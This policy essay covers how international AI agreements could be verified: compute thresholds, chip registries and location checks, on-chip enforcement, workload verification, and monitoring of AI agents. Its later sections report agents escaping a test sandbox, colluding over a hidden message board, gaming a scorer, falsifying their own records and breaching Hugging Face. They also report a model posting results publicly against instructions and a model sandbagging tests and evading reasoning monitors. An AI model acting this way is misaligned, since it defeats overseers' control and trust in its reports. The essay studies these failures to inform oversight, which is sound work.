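A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which special duties apply. Regulators would rather judge a system by its abilities, but as Belfield points out, they often learn of these only after training or even release, whereas a developer knows the size of a run beforehand. In 2024, 10^26 FLOP was becoming the usual threshold. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that used it, but California adopted the same number in its frontier AI law later that year. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. Thresholds this high take little effort to apply because they affect only a few companies, each with one or two such runs a year.

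Scher and colleagues propose far lower thresholds because they want to stop progress towards superintelligence. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They set these limits cautiously because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The ban would cover a new model trained with as much compute as R1, which used about four times the limit, but anyone can already download R1 itself.

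Any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C FLOP today will take C/g^t FLOP in t years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for the research group Epoch AI. That study's margin of error is wide, with the computation needed for a given performance halving every 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in early 2025. A factor of 6 is slightly above the study's range.

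The table shows how the computing power needed for a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today changes over time. A 100-day run of that size needs about 11,600 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The last column gives the number of these chips needed for the same result four years later.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP after two years | FLOP after four years | Chips for a 100-day run after four years |
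|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 143 |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 45 |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 9 |

Nine chips fit in a single rack, whereas 143 make up a small data centre. Progress in reducing the computation needed is also uneven. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning.

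Regulators could respond by moving the threshold, but proposals differ on the direction. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it always covers only the few largest systems. Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that it must fall, since the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach. A rising threshold keeps attention on the newest systems, where unfamiliar dangers are likely to appear first, but it stops covering systems with abilities that seemed dangerous a few years earlier. An agreement meant to address both dangers would need two thresholds. The falling threshold cannot fall forever, because it would eventually cover home computers. Its main benefit for developers who already have aligned AI is time to prepare defences. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, they would have about four years between seeing a dangerous ability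 in their own systems and seeing it in a project a hundredth the size.

### Registering new chips and finding old ones

A threshold is of little use unless someone knows where the chips are. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and logging every transfer, from factory to data centre to destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The burden would be small because these companies can easily track their own stock, and only about one in 400,000 chips made would need tracking. No international registry exists yet. The main drawback of creating one may be the commercial and strategic information it would hold, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of compute governance.

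Belfield's next phase adds a chain of custody and random audits, which let an auditor check a sample of chips instead of all of them. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and the auditor checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1 per cent missing, 12 checks give an 11 per cent chance, which was enough to deter the patient developer in the repeated game, and 300 checks give 95 per cent. But 1 per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 checks.

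This arithmetic assumes that the owner cannot predict the checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, raises this concern about a bill now before the US Congress. The bill's March 2026 text refers to "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice inspections for the same reason.

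A registry of new chips leaves out the millions already sold. Belfield is not very worried about these because chips go out of date within a few years, so anyone who wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying. Scher and colleagues are more concerned because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if that becomes a small share of the total. They want governments to search for these chips using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Belfield's argument is good enough if the worry is a rival at the frontier, but the search is necessary if the worry is an outsider repeating a four-year-old result on old hardware, and it is the least developed step in the procedure.

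### Checking who rents the chips

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal who uses it. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, issued a rule to stop customers from evading those controls by renting chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

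The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 TPP. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but about two months to match the computation used to train R1. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power to train a useful model, but not one at today's frontier.

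The duties on sellers and data centres are heavy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, though recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly.

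Customer checks are thus the most readily available step in the procedure, but their legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the agency had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress may now grant those powers. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. None of the three is law yet.

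The present checks are based on the customer's nationality, which is the wrong criterion for a safety agreement because a reckless American or European company can rent as much computing power as it can pay for. A provider would also need to check whether the customer had declared its training run and met the agreed conditions. Belfield suggests a similar system in which cloud companies would report very large jobs to the government, which would refuse concentrations of chips to developers that avoid oversight.

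### Confirming where chips are

The second of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to tell whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted methods as inspections, statements by the company, and signals that reveal a chip's location (pings). The government would choose among them, and under the March text, it would have up to a year after the act passes to impose the requirement.

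A ping checks a chip's location by timing its reply. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal must travel there and back. Cables and routers add delay, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, but it is a reason to send an inspector. The method needs a server near each data centre and a key that the owner cannot extract. An owner who could extract the key could put it in a device beside the server, which would then answer for a chip in another country.

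Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

Until recently, people disagreed about whether companies can do this at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. No written record supports his account, and Nvidia did not confirm it, but on 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting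 out AI chips) outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends operating data to an Nvidia service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the program also estimates location from communication delay. Chips from the two newest generations can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The H100 and related chips cannot do so through this program, which makes it weakest for the older stock that is also missing from any registry. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of those in use. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. It has given no start date for the requirement,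 and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

### Building the rules into the chip

An on-chip mechanism could prove more than a chip's location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious design, called FlexHEG. Suppose two states agree not to train any model above 10^26 FLOP unless it has certain safety features, but neither will let the other inspect its data centres.

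First, the manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read all the data and instructions going in and out. It also holds a secret key for signing statements.

When a training run begins, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips authenticate one another and start counting the computation used. At the end, they combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. The other state can check the signature without learning the exact figure, the model's design or the data. This would avoid a problem in the race models, where learning a rival's strength can make a close race more dangerous.

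The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as stopping a run if the count reaches 10^26 and the safety features are missing. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner, a regulator or several states jointly could write these rules. To keep the rules and security up to date, the processor could require a software update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip whenever an update is overdue.

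If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

No chip on sale works this way. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a government laboratory with unlimited time and a supply of chips to practise on, and both states would have to trust the factory. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's existing system for encrypted computing did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, let alone thousands. Rules about ability are harder to enforce than rules about FLOP, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests the chip runs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that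 some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. A limit on how many chips can be linked together, which Sastry and colleagues also suggest, would be a more modest first step.

Weak demand may be as much of an obstacle to FlexHEG chips as engineering. Petrie and colleagues expected American export policy to drive development, partly through a January 2025 framework that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres. The government never enforced the framework. The November rule formally ended it, including its controls on model weights and its scheme for approved data centres (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Chip Security Act might revive some demand, but a company could satisfy the March text with inspections and no new hardware. Even if FlexHEG chips went on sale tomorrow, older chips without the technology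 would remain useful for years.

### How tracking fails

Smugglers can take chips out of the tracking system altogether. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that diversion was small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally that year. The upper end of that range would be enough for several frontier projects. Signs of smuggling include imports out of proportion to a country's economy, resellers with no history, chips that stop responding to pings, and power use that doesn't match the chips a site reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A site with 10,000 busy H100s should draw roughly 14 megawatts including cooling, so an operator that reports that many but draws 3 megawatts would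 need to explain the difference.

A developer could also split a run between many small sites. Training normally happens in one place because the chips exchange data constantly, and long connections slow them down. Better methods are reducing this slowdown, and it is tolerable if the threshold is low enough. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. One such cluster would take about two years to reach their banned level of 10^24 FLOP. Eight could reach it in 100 days for about $4 million, or perhaps two or three times that allowing for slow connections. The American rental rule addresses this by adding up the capacity of data centres that share work, but each operator would have to know about the others. Investigators could look for heavy, regular traffic between sites and for a common buyer behind separate orders.

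Distillation takes even less computation. A developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability without the computation that produced it. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, publishing smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples made with the large one. A developer secretly distilling a rival's model would have to send it a very large number of systematic questions, often through many accounts. The rival is in the best position to notice this, and it can limit access and check its customers much as a cloud provider does. A regulator could also count the stronger model's training computation towards the smaller model's total. None of these measures helps once the stronger model's weights are public.

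Finally, a developer can improve results without a larger training run by letting the model compute for longer on each question, as OpenAI has done with its reasoning models since 2024. A training threshold doesn't detect this, but a steep rise in a model's abilities as the computing budget for each task grows is a sign of it. Long computation also needs chips, so limits on a developer's total stock of them still work, provided that somebody can check what the located chips are computing. Small specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as some military ones, escape both kinds of limit, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governing them will need other tools.

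### Two designs for an agreement

Belfield and MIRI would combine these steps into very different agreements. MIRI's draft calls for a halt, while members of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would sell advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to be following its rules on frontier AI. Belfield's model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states may not export nuclear material to countries outside international safeguards.

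| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe frontier development under inspection | A stop to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades |
| First members | The United States and its allies, probably without China | The United States and China |
| Training | Extra scrutiny above about 10^26 FLOP | A ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22 |
| Chips | New state-of-the-art chips | All large clusters, old and new |
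| Research | No limits | Narrow bans on work that advances general AI |
| Main pressure on outsiders | No advanced chips | Export controls and sanctions, then stronger measures |

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that a halt is the only acceptable response. Most of their case depends on alignment being unsolved. If several developers have aligned systems, the argument applies only to the next generation, which those developers may not know how to align. Scher and colleagues add that other problems, such as concentration of power and misuse, would justify years of delay even if alignment were solved quickly, but these problems support a slower pace more clearly than a total ban. Their draft is also meant to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of models as well as their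 training. Developers with advanced aligned AI would already have passed that point, which would make a halt harder to enforce. An agreement among these developers could use MIRI's methods for finding chips and capping clusters, but would probably have to license large runs instead of forbidding them.

Belfield's plan fits this situation better because it lets development continue. But he thinks American fears of espionage and Chinese objections to export controls would probably keep China out, and an agreement without China cannot restrain both Chinese and American developers. MIRI is right to start with those two countries, though it admits that neither yet has the political will.

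His main incentive also depends on the offer of chips being real. A state that loses its chip supply for cheating has a reason to comply if complying would restore it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after those the government now allows, for at least 18 months, whatever China does about safety. Nvidia has already stopped its licensed sales of the older H200 to China. Such controls may slow Chinese developers, but the United States cannot use the same chips to reward restraint unless it is willing to sell them.

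## Monitoring large AI projects automatically

A registry can show that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, but not whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. It also can't show what a developer's AI systems do on the developer's own network, where some now work for days with little supervision. Automated monitoring would have to cover both the chips and these internal systems. Outside inspectors could check data centres mainly with logs and sensors. Developers already monitor their own AI systems, mainly with other AI systems, and in 2026 they learned a lot about how this can go wrong.

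### Checking what a data centre computes

A check starts with a declared workload, which is the developer's own account of the model it trained or ran, the data and code it used, and the chips and hours the work took. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors must confirm that each declared workload happened as described and that no undeclared workload used the same chips.

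Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check declared training runs in 2023. As training gradually changes a model's weights, the developer stores a full copy of them at regular intervals, and the chips record a short fingerprint, or hash, of each copy. The hash is a string of digits computed from the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, but changing even one weight would produce a different hash. Because the chips record the hashes during the run, the developer can't substitute different copies afterwards.

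Inspectors later choose random segments of the run, each covering the work between one stored copy and the next. On a computer that both sides trust, they load the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. They must allow a small margin because chips round numbers slightly differently.

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 segments, and the developer falsified 300 of them to hide 3 × 10^24 FLOP of other work, a little less than DeepSeek used to train R1. If inspectors re-run a random 1 per cent of segments, they have a 99 per cent chance of missing any given false one. The chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time. The re-runs take 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips could do in under twelve days.

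As with random audits of chips, these figures assume that the developer cannot predict the inspectors' choice, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues list the second assumption as an open research problem, because a developer might design code or data to pass the test. If a re-run exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching 300 would fall to 78 per cent. The trusted computer is another obstacle, because it would hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the requirement "a tall order".

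Re-running the declared jobs would not reveal a job the developer left out of its declaration. To find one, inspectors add up the time the declared jobs needed and compare it with the time the chips had available. In 30 days, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the declared jobs account for 98 per cent of that, the rest is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than enough to train another R1. The developer could also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. Chips rarely reach full speed, so it might claim that a job ran at 30 per cent of full speed when it ran at 40, and use a quarter of the declared time for something else. Inspectors therefore need good estimates of how fast each kind of job can run, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem.

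### Measuring power and traffic

Physical measurements provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's logs. The current a chip draws follows a different pattern when it trains a model than when it serves one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether this pattern could expose hidden training on one Nvidia H200 chip. He used a probe to record the chip's supply current while it served a model and while it was idle. He then fitted a program to these recordings to flag anything unlike them, without showing it any examples of training.

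On a test day, the program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson describes two other studies from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, that fitted classifiers to labelled examples of training. These classifiers were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but their detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises that were not in those examples.

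Kimpson's method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. If they omit something legitimate, the monitor raises alarms almost continuously, so inspectors know it is broken. If they are contaminated with prohibited work, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving inspectors any reason to suspect a fault. Inspectors can check for this by giving the monitor work they know to be training. A sound monitor flagged all of it, and one faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent, but some contaminated monitors still pass this test. The experiment also used one chip and a tiny model, and did not include an operator who adapts to the monitor.

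A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, gives inspectors more detail. Chips that train a model together exchange large updates after every step, so their traffic reveals a lot about the job. The tap would compare the traffic with the declared workload and report only discrepancies.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical and then worry less about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each cluster of, say, 128 chips fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside. A link that carries 4 million bytes a second can send about a million tokens of text a second, which is plenty for answering questions. The updates for a model with a trillion weights might be 2 trillion bytes, which would take almost six days to send once over the same link. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted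 speed would probably have to fall over time.

### Proving that a test used the real model

An agreement may require developers to pass safety tests before deploying a model. Outsiders would then want proof that the developer tested the model it deploys rather than a safer one. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shields the data inside it from the machine's owner.

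The developer loads its encrypted model into the protected area, and the inspectors load their test questions. The protected area computes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test, and issues a signed statement containing the fingerprint and the score. This keeps the weights hidden from the inspectors and the questions hidden from the developer. Later, the data centre that serves customers produces a fingerprint of the model it is running. If the two fingerprints match, the score applies to the deployed model.

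The signature doesn't prove that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. A verified test is therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks it.

The table draws on the assessments of Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Kimpson.

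| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | Whether a training run matches its description | Weights, data and code, if the trusted computer is secure | Needs a jointly trusted computer and better tests for forgery |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared job | The content of the traffic | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
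| Power sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared kind of work | Nearly everything else | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Slow outside links | That a cluster cannot usefully join a large run | All code and data | Needs minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Protected evaluation | The score of an identified model | The weights and the test questions | Simple versions are close; current chips may not withstand a state |
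| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know | Depends on narrow rules about what staff may report | Could start now; effectiveness uncertain |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access to data centres can do without much of the missing technology, so political will could make up for some of the delay. A government that refuses to let inspectors in would have to wait for the hardware, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of it needed years of work.

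### Why most alarms may be false

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of illicit projects (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of lawful ones (its false-alarm rate). If inspectors apply it to 10,000 projects, of which 5 are illicit, it will flag on average 4.95 illicit projects and 99.95 lawful ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of those roughly 105 alarms are correct.

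If the same detector covered only 20 frontier projects, one of them illicit, a much larger share of its alarms would be correct, about 84 per cent. Very low compute thresholds reduce this share by bringing in many small, lawful projects. For half of the alarms among the 10,000 projects to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

Sensors on individual chips have the same problem on a larger scale. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced false alarms as often as Kimpson's did, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. A large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones. A test on a single chip can't show how well that would work.

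Inspectors should therefore treat a first alarm as a reason to look again. If they apply a second, independent test of the same accuracy to the 105 flagged projects, about 4.9 illicit projects and one lawful project will fail it, so 83 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct. The second test must use different evidence, because a lawful project that triggered the power sensor with unusual code would probably trigger a second power sensor too. Re-running some of the project's work could clear it. In the repeated game, false alarms that ended the agreement made cheating harder to deter, so inspectors should settle doubtful cases before anyone imposes a penalty.

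### Watching AI agents inside a developer

An agent is an AI system that works through a task by issuing commands to a computer, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A developer may run thousands of agents at once, far more than its staff can follow. The transcript of an agent's work contains its instructions, its chain of thought, the commands it issued and their results. Security software separately records which accounts the agents use and which machines they contact.

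OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its agents' reasoning, actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft or attempts to get around security. It describes this monitoring in its August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the system uses activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the numbers inside a running model, and automated investigators that work in several stages.

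When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff previously needed a reason to stop an experiment, but this rule makes pausing the default when they are in doubt. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

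The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's own figure for the computing cost of the monitoring. That is a substantial amount, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could use the same chips for its next model without outsiders easily being able to tell. At present the alarms go to OpenAI's own employees, who can also stop the work, so the monitoring protects OpenAI against its agents but gives other developers no evidence about OpenAI. They would have that evidence only if someone outside the company received the alarms, or could at least check a log that the company cannot alter.

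### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Many safeguards judge one action at a time and allow it, block it, or ask the user for permission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this fails for agents that work for hours or days. Each step can look acceptable while the steps together lead to something no user would have approved. In one case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the model also posted them on a public website. The company soon closed the post, but this did not undo the release, because several outsiders had already copied the method. They included a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the post as its source.

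OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

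The evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself. Sending the warning to the user is also questionable, since someone who has waited two days for an agent to finish may be tempted to dismiss it.

### What the monitors saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests without some of the usual safeguards so that they would show the models' full abilities. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's report lists several earlier warnings.

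| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced this to a test; the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service that agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and revoked their access; tests resumed on 7 July |
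| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff found a probable link to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests |

OpenAI's tools raised one alarm two weeks before the breach and a second six days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company both missed and failed to act on warnings. The failure to act seems more serious. The on-call staff in June knew which test had caused the alert, and they may not have been surprised that a test of hacking ability produced hacking. In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

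On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and agents kept extending their access to OpenAI's own systems until at least 16:48. The current rules would have given staff about an hour after a severe alert to pause the work or show that the alarm was false. The most serious intrusions that day began more than two and a half hours after the alert, so the rule would have prevented them if staff had followed it.

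OpenAI says that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company tuned its methods after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI had already been monitoring agents' reasoning for some time before July, but mainly in coding work by its staff. Research tests, including the one involved in the breach, had much less coverage. OpenAI now aims to monitor every job in which a model can use tools. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) raises the same concern about all stages of training.

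The report also suggests where monitors should look hardest. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. A monitor could give extra attention to agents that have been failing at the same task for a long time.

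### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. After six days at OpenAI, they reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks.

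Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's before publishing. Either way, a developer should not rely solely on records that an agent can influence. Network logs and power measurements are harder to alter if the agent cannot reach the equipment that records them.

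METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which is a lot of access for an outside investigation, but there were still limits. The investigators could not read that much text themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It also admits that, when editing the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

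METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the alerts or its planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, whether copies of a model had colluded, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it could help prevent the next incident but would be too slow to stop one in progress.

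### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors that read agents' reasoning are useful only while that reasoning reveals what the agents are doing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model's documentation refers to a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

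OpenAI offers several reassurances. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. But if monitors can see less of Astra's thinking, they might raise fewer flags even if its conduct had not improved. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects limits better, so better conduct probably explains part of the drop, but the flag counts alone are not enough to tell how much.

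Astra's design may be part of the cause. It is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

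If unreadable reasoning makes models more capable, developers face another prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. A shared standard could resolve it, but developers would have to disclose enough about their designs for others to verify compliance. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to examine models without relying on their written reasoning. Meanwhile, it has extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

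### An inspector that both sides could trust

Sensors cannot check compliance with some rules. Suppose two governments agree not to train AI to disable each other's power grids. An inspector would have to read research plans, training data and test results, which neither government would willingly show the other. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could read this material instead and report only its conclusion.

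The two governments might first agree on one model and one set of instructions, and record a fingerprint of each. Both would test the model for as long as they liked, using honest records and records with planted violations. They would then run it in a sealed room under joint guard. The model would read the files and give one of four answers: compliant, in violation, unclear, or more evidence needed. Guards from both sides would erase everything except the answer before anyone left.

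The government under inspection would worry mainly about leaks. A choice among four answers carries two bits of information, so a thousand inspections could reveal at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, provided no other information got out. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up about 2 trillion bytes. A treacherous inspector could not smuggle out a model this way, but 250 bytes would be enough for a password or a valuable hint about a design.

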